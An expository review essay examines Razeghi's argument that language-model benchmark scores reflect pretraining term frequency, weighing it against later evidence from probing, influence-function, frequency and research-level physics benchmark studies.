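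Models may fail because they misread a chart or because they misuse what they have read. Misreading was a major problem in 2025. *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same small datasets drawn as different kinds of charts. GPT-4o's accuracy on bar charts was 85.0% with the values printed on the bars and 53.4% without them. The team also covered parts of each image in turn to see which parts affected the answer. On 100 bar charts without printed values, the open model InternVL2 relied on the right parts of the image 86 times, but gave the right value in only 52 of those cases. In the other 34, which made up most of its errors, it misjudged the height of the bar against the axis. This fits the results in *Plot Twist*, where models did well on pie charts with printed values and badly on charts that required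 them to use an axis.

Garre and colleagues also found that most failures on their professional charts were visual, such as misreading a sparsely labelled axis. Giving models more time to reason raised their scores by a median of only 4.5 points, as one would expect if they had already misread the chart. This diagnosis is based on the models of July 2026 and may not hold for the much better models released since.

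Questions that require more interpretation produce a different mix of errors. *DataVista* (2026) examined 120 wrong answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about videos containing charts, and attributed 47.5% to misperception, 42.5% to faulty reasoning and only 0.8% to arithmetic. In most of the reasoning errors, the model misjudged whether the evidence supported a claim, often after reading the chart correctly.

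In *Encoded but Not Routed*, Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models judged whether charts supported scientific claims. They trained a probing classifier, the kind of tool that AutoPrompt was meant to avoid, to predict the right verdict from the numbers inside each model. For InternVL3-8B on basic bar charts, the classifier was right 82.7% of the time, while the model's own answers were right only 56.2%. A classifier that saw only the claims did much worse, so the extra information must have come from the charts.

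Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models take in the relevant information but fail to use it. However, some of the classifier's success may come from its own training. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the test used only 162 different claims. Asking a model to describe the chart before giving its verdict, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, raised InternVL3-8B's score by 4.6 points but lowered the two Qwen models' scores by 3.3 and 13.5 points.

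## Her argument about reasoning claims, and the evidence since

Since 2022, Razeghi has argued that benchmark scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a model saw in training, and that a high score alone does not justify claiming that the model can reason. Her experiments with arithmetic and charts support this argument.

The fullest version of her argument is in the discussion section of the 2022 paper on number frequency. GPT-3's developers had checked for memorisation by counting arithmetic phrases and by removing test questions that shared a run of 13 words with the pretraining data. Razeghi and colleagues reply that such checks are insufficient, because accuracy in their own tests varied with a much simpler statistic, how often a single number appeared in pretraining. A question can pass both checks and still be easier for a model because its numbers are common.

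They recommend that every evaluation of reasoning take the pretraining data into account, and that researchers show a model's accuracy holds up on less frequent terms before claiming that it reasons. One way to do this is to report the performance gap alongside accuracy, perhaps leaving out terms below a minimum frequency, since nobody would expect a model to handle words that hardly appear in its pretraining data.

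Razeghi and colleagues suggested that a gap of zero may be necessary for a claim of reasoning, and judged that the models of the time did not meet this condition. They doubted that it is sufficient, since "what exactly constitutes 'reasoning' remains ill-defined". Their results show that a model can have a gap of zero by failing on common and rare numbers alike, as GPT-J-6B did when it got 1% of the conversions from hours to minutes right without any solved examples. A model that had memorised every product up to 99 × 99 would also have a gap of zero, with perfect accuracy.

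It is more debatable whether a zero gap is necessary. People who know long multiplication still make more mistakes on 87 × 49 than on 20 × 4, and common numbers tend to be easier. A gap counts against a model only if the questions are equally difficult, which the 2022 study did not ensure. Even then, a small gap could come from occasional slips in a sound procedure. The test works better as a matter of degree. The larger the gap on equally difficult questions, the less likely the model is to have a reliable general method.

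Razeghi's public comments have been about robustness. She told Murray that the models' "performance is pretty sensitive to statistics from the pre-training data", and that this raised "serious concerns about the robustness of their reasoning capabilities". She hoped more people would consider the pretraining data when evaluating models.

By 2024 she was applying the argument to large models in general, including those that take images. In her dissertation abstract, Razeghi notes that people already use such models in education, legal analysis and science. If researchers cannot separate a model's behaviour from its pretraining data, she asks, "how can we trust these systems in real-world, high-stakes applications?" In the abstract for her November 2024 talk, she described the work as a caution against "overly optimistic interpretations" of standard test results. Her evidence in both abstracts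 is that models do well on benchmarks and then fail at basic tasks, but she does not conclude in either that they cannot reason.

Her advice is hard to apply to the leading models because most companies keep their training data secret. This secrecy had already prevented her from explaining the chart results. If her rule is taken literally, no one outside those companies could establish that a leading model reasons, however well it performed.

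### How others read the result

Some of the paper's admirers made stronger claims than Razeghi did. In April 2022 she and Singh appeared on *Machine Learning Street Talk*, a podcast hosted by Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar. The description of the episode, *#73* (2022), credits her with demonstrating that language models succeed at reasoning tasks only by memorising their training data. A UC Irvine web page, *Machine Learning Street Talk*, repeats the claim. According to Murray, Duggar said during the episode that the paper "proves it's not doing reasoning", and Scarfe called the work "a bit of a reality check". Murray's own summary was more careful, saying that the models may do well because they have memorised the data.

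On Twitter, Gary Marcus called the result "incredibly important", a comment on its significance rather than on what it showed. Jeff Dean described an analysis showing that accuracy on arithmetic "is correlated with the training set term frequency of the numbers", a description that the data fully support.

The results give the memorisation reading some support. GPT-J-6B's gap in multiplication was largest, at about 90 points, when the team ranked problems by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer. A model that relied on associations between numbers and answers would produce this pattern, but so might one that was more accurate on small products, since small numbers are also more common. The published version's test for memorised problems also suggests that stored answers don't fully explain the results.

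Duggar's version is even stronger, and the data do not support it. A model without a reliable method for multiplying two-digit numbers may still have a partial or unreliable one, and tests of three small models don't show what larger models do.

The podcast description also reports that accuracy was "linearly correlated" with frequency. The paper reports a strong correlation but does not call it linear, and it plots at least some of the frequencies on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on such a graph means that each tenfold increase in frequency raises accuracy by about the same amount, so the same gain takes far more additional appearances when a number is already common.

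### Evidence that models learn procedures

The best evidence against the memorisation reading comes from Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They looked for the individual training documents that made a model more likely to produce a particular answer. If models solve mathematical problems by recalling answers, those documents should contain the answers. Laura Ruis had expected to find the answers there, according to the team's blog post about the study.

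The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to train the model again without it and see how the answer's probability changed. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so the team used influence functions, which estimate the result from gradients:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, L is its training loss on the document, and f is the log-probability of the answer. The term −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the parameters would shift if the document had slightly more weight in training. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, adjusts for some parameters being easier to move than others. Multiplying by ∇f gives the effect of that shift on the answer's log-probability. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so the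 team used an approximation.

Ruis and colleagues studied two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical tasks were two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, and solving linear equations. The team chose tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate and had the models write out their working. They then ranked 5 million documents, a sample of the pretraining data, by their influence on each response.

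For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the team found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, even when they counted cases where the answers to separate steps appeared in separate documents. The influential documents often showed a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. One document contained a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1).

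The same documents also tended to influence different mathematical questions of the same type. When two questions had the same format and required the same steps with different numbers, the correlation between their influence scores was often around 0.9. Between factual questions, it averaged 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger. Some of the similarity came from formatting, because two questions that needed the same procedure but looked different had a correlation of 0.55. Formatting alone doesn't explain the pattern, though, since questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation. The evidence is weaker for linear equations, where the correlation averaged 0.16.

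An answer can only rank highly if it is in the sample, so Ruis and colleagues checked a random part of the sample for answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in documents ranked below the top 500, which is good evidence that the smaller model was not relying on those answers. For slopes and equations, they found answers to only three steps, so the absence of answers near the top is less informative there. The models might also have relied on rare documents outside the sample, which the team considers unlikely for such simple arithmetic but cannot rule out.

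These findings conflict with the podcast's description much more than with Razeghi's own position. Ruis and colleagues say they do not deny that models' reasoning is brittle or dependent on pretraining statistics. A model can learn a procedure and still carry it out more reliably with common numbers. To calculate 23 × 18, for example, it might work out 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 8 = 184, then add them to get 414. Suppose it gets each of the three steps right 95% of the time with common numbers but 80% of the time with rarer ones, and that errors in the steps are independent. Using the same procedure, it would solve about 86% of the common problems (0.95³) but only about 51% of the rarer ones (0.80³).

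The two studies also tested different things. Razeghi and colleagues asked models for the product immediately, while Ruis and colleagues asked for step-by-step working on tasks that the models already did well. Writing out the steps gives a model more chance to use a procedure. Ruis and colleagues did not compare accuracy on common and rare numbers, so their models may also have done better on common ones. They found no evidence that documents about one type of problem helped with another, which suggests that the procedures were fairly specific.

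### Later studies of frequency

Other researchers have since found links between frequency and performance outside arithmetic. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines how models store facts. It covers GPT-J-6B, the main model in the 2022 study, and two versions of OLMo, whose training data is also public. Yanai Elazar, one of the senior authors, had worked with Razeghi on mathematical training data.

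A model represents a name such as "Miles Davis" as a vector, a long list of numbers. For some kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays, a single linear formula, o = Ws + b, turns the musician's vector s into a vector o that yields the right instrument. The same formula works for nearly every musician. Merullo and colleagues fitted such a formula for each kind of fact, then tested it by editing the vector for one name and checking whether the model's answer changed as the formula predicted. If an edit to "Miles Davis" makes the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet", the formula has captured something the model uses.

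The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the two halves of a fact occurred together in the training data. It was usually above 90% once the pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 for GPT-J-6B and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It made little difference whether the model reached this point early or late in training. However, high frequency was not essential for correct answers. Given five solved examples, the larger OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

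This work could also make Razeghi's advice easier to follow. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to estimate a term's frequency from measurements of these formulas in OLMo, then applied it to GPT-J-6B. For the second half of a fact, such as the instrument, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for estimates based on the model's output probabilities. These estimates are too rough to show which of two numbers with similar frequencies, such as 23 and 24, is more common. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which companies such as OpenAI don't release for their leading models.

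Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, compared the wording of test questions with pretraining data. Greater overlap was mostly associated with better performance on tasks that require using language for some purpose rather than knowing its grammar. They also changed words in the questions while preserving the meaning, and found that models were fragile under these changes, though less so on grammatical tasks. Changing the wording is a more direct test than comparing questions that already differ, because the underlying task stays the same.

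The 2022 paper had called for experiments that intervene in training. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, did this by training models from scratch on different collections of text. They measured how well each collection's vocabulary matched a benchmark's with the formula

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is that word's share of the training text. A lower value means a closer match. If a word makes up 1% of a benchmark, it adds about 0.10 bits when it is one in every 1,000 words of the training text, and about 0.12 bits when it is one in every 4,000.

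Across ten benchmarks, models did better when their training text matched the benchmarks more closely. But the text collections also differed in quality and subject, so Kim and colleagues selected the best-matching documents within a single collection, using seven benchmarks as the target, and kept the amount of training constant. In one collection, accuracy on those seven rose by about 14 points for each one-bit improvement in the match, while accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. Leaked test questions explain little of the gain. When the team removed documents that overlapped with the benchmarks and retrained one model, its gain fell only from 4.1 to 3.4 points.

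This strongly supports Razeghi's general argument, since the choice of training text raised scores on particular benchmarks without a comparable improvement elsewhere. It doesn't isolate the effect of word frequency, because documents that share a benchmark's vocabulary probably share its subject matter too. It also doesn't confirm the arithmetic result. The measure didn't predict which collection would produce the best scores on MathQA, a mathematics benchmark. That is unsurprising, since the measure compares a whole benchmark's vocabulary with the training text, whereas Razeghi and colleagues compared individual numbers within one task.

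### What current models can do

Memorisation alone does not explain how well the best current models do. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading specialist up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web and run programs, and 46 without web search. The team initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but found on checking that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

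Most of the problems require adapting a known method. One asks about the Page time of a black string, a quantity from black hole research, in four dimensions. A published paper works out a similar case in five. GPT-6 Astra made the necessary changes and got the right answer. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. One would expect this mistake from a model that retrieves a similar case without working through the new one.

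Memory still contributes a great deal. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from earlier papers, and Chandra and colleagues infer from how the leading models scored without web search that these models have memorised much of the physics literature. They also cannot rule out that some solutions leaked, because some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems. Leaks are unlikely to account for 49 correct answers, particularly where the model was right and the expert's original solution was wrong.

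The results do not show whether GPT-6 Astra would pass Razeghi's frequency test. Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often the relevant terms appeared in its training data, and 50 problems are too few for a useful comparison. Each tenth of the problems would contain only five, so the four failures without web search could produce a gap as large as 80 points or none at all. The model could also run programs in both versions of the test, so it did not have to do the arithmetic itself. The high scores do suggest that it can work reliably on specialised subjects, which presumably make up a tiny part of its training text.

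When companies keep their training data secret, testing models on unpublished problems can partly substitute for inspecting it. A model is unlikely to have memorised an answer that has never appeared in public. But new problems can still contain common numbers, familiar terms and well-known methods, so using them does not remove the effect that Razeghi and colleagues measured in 2022.
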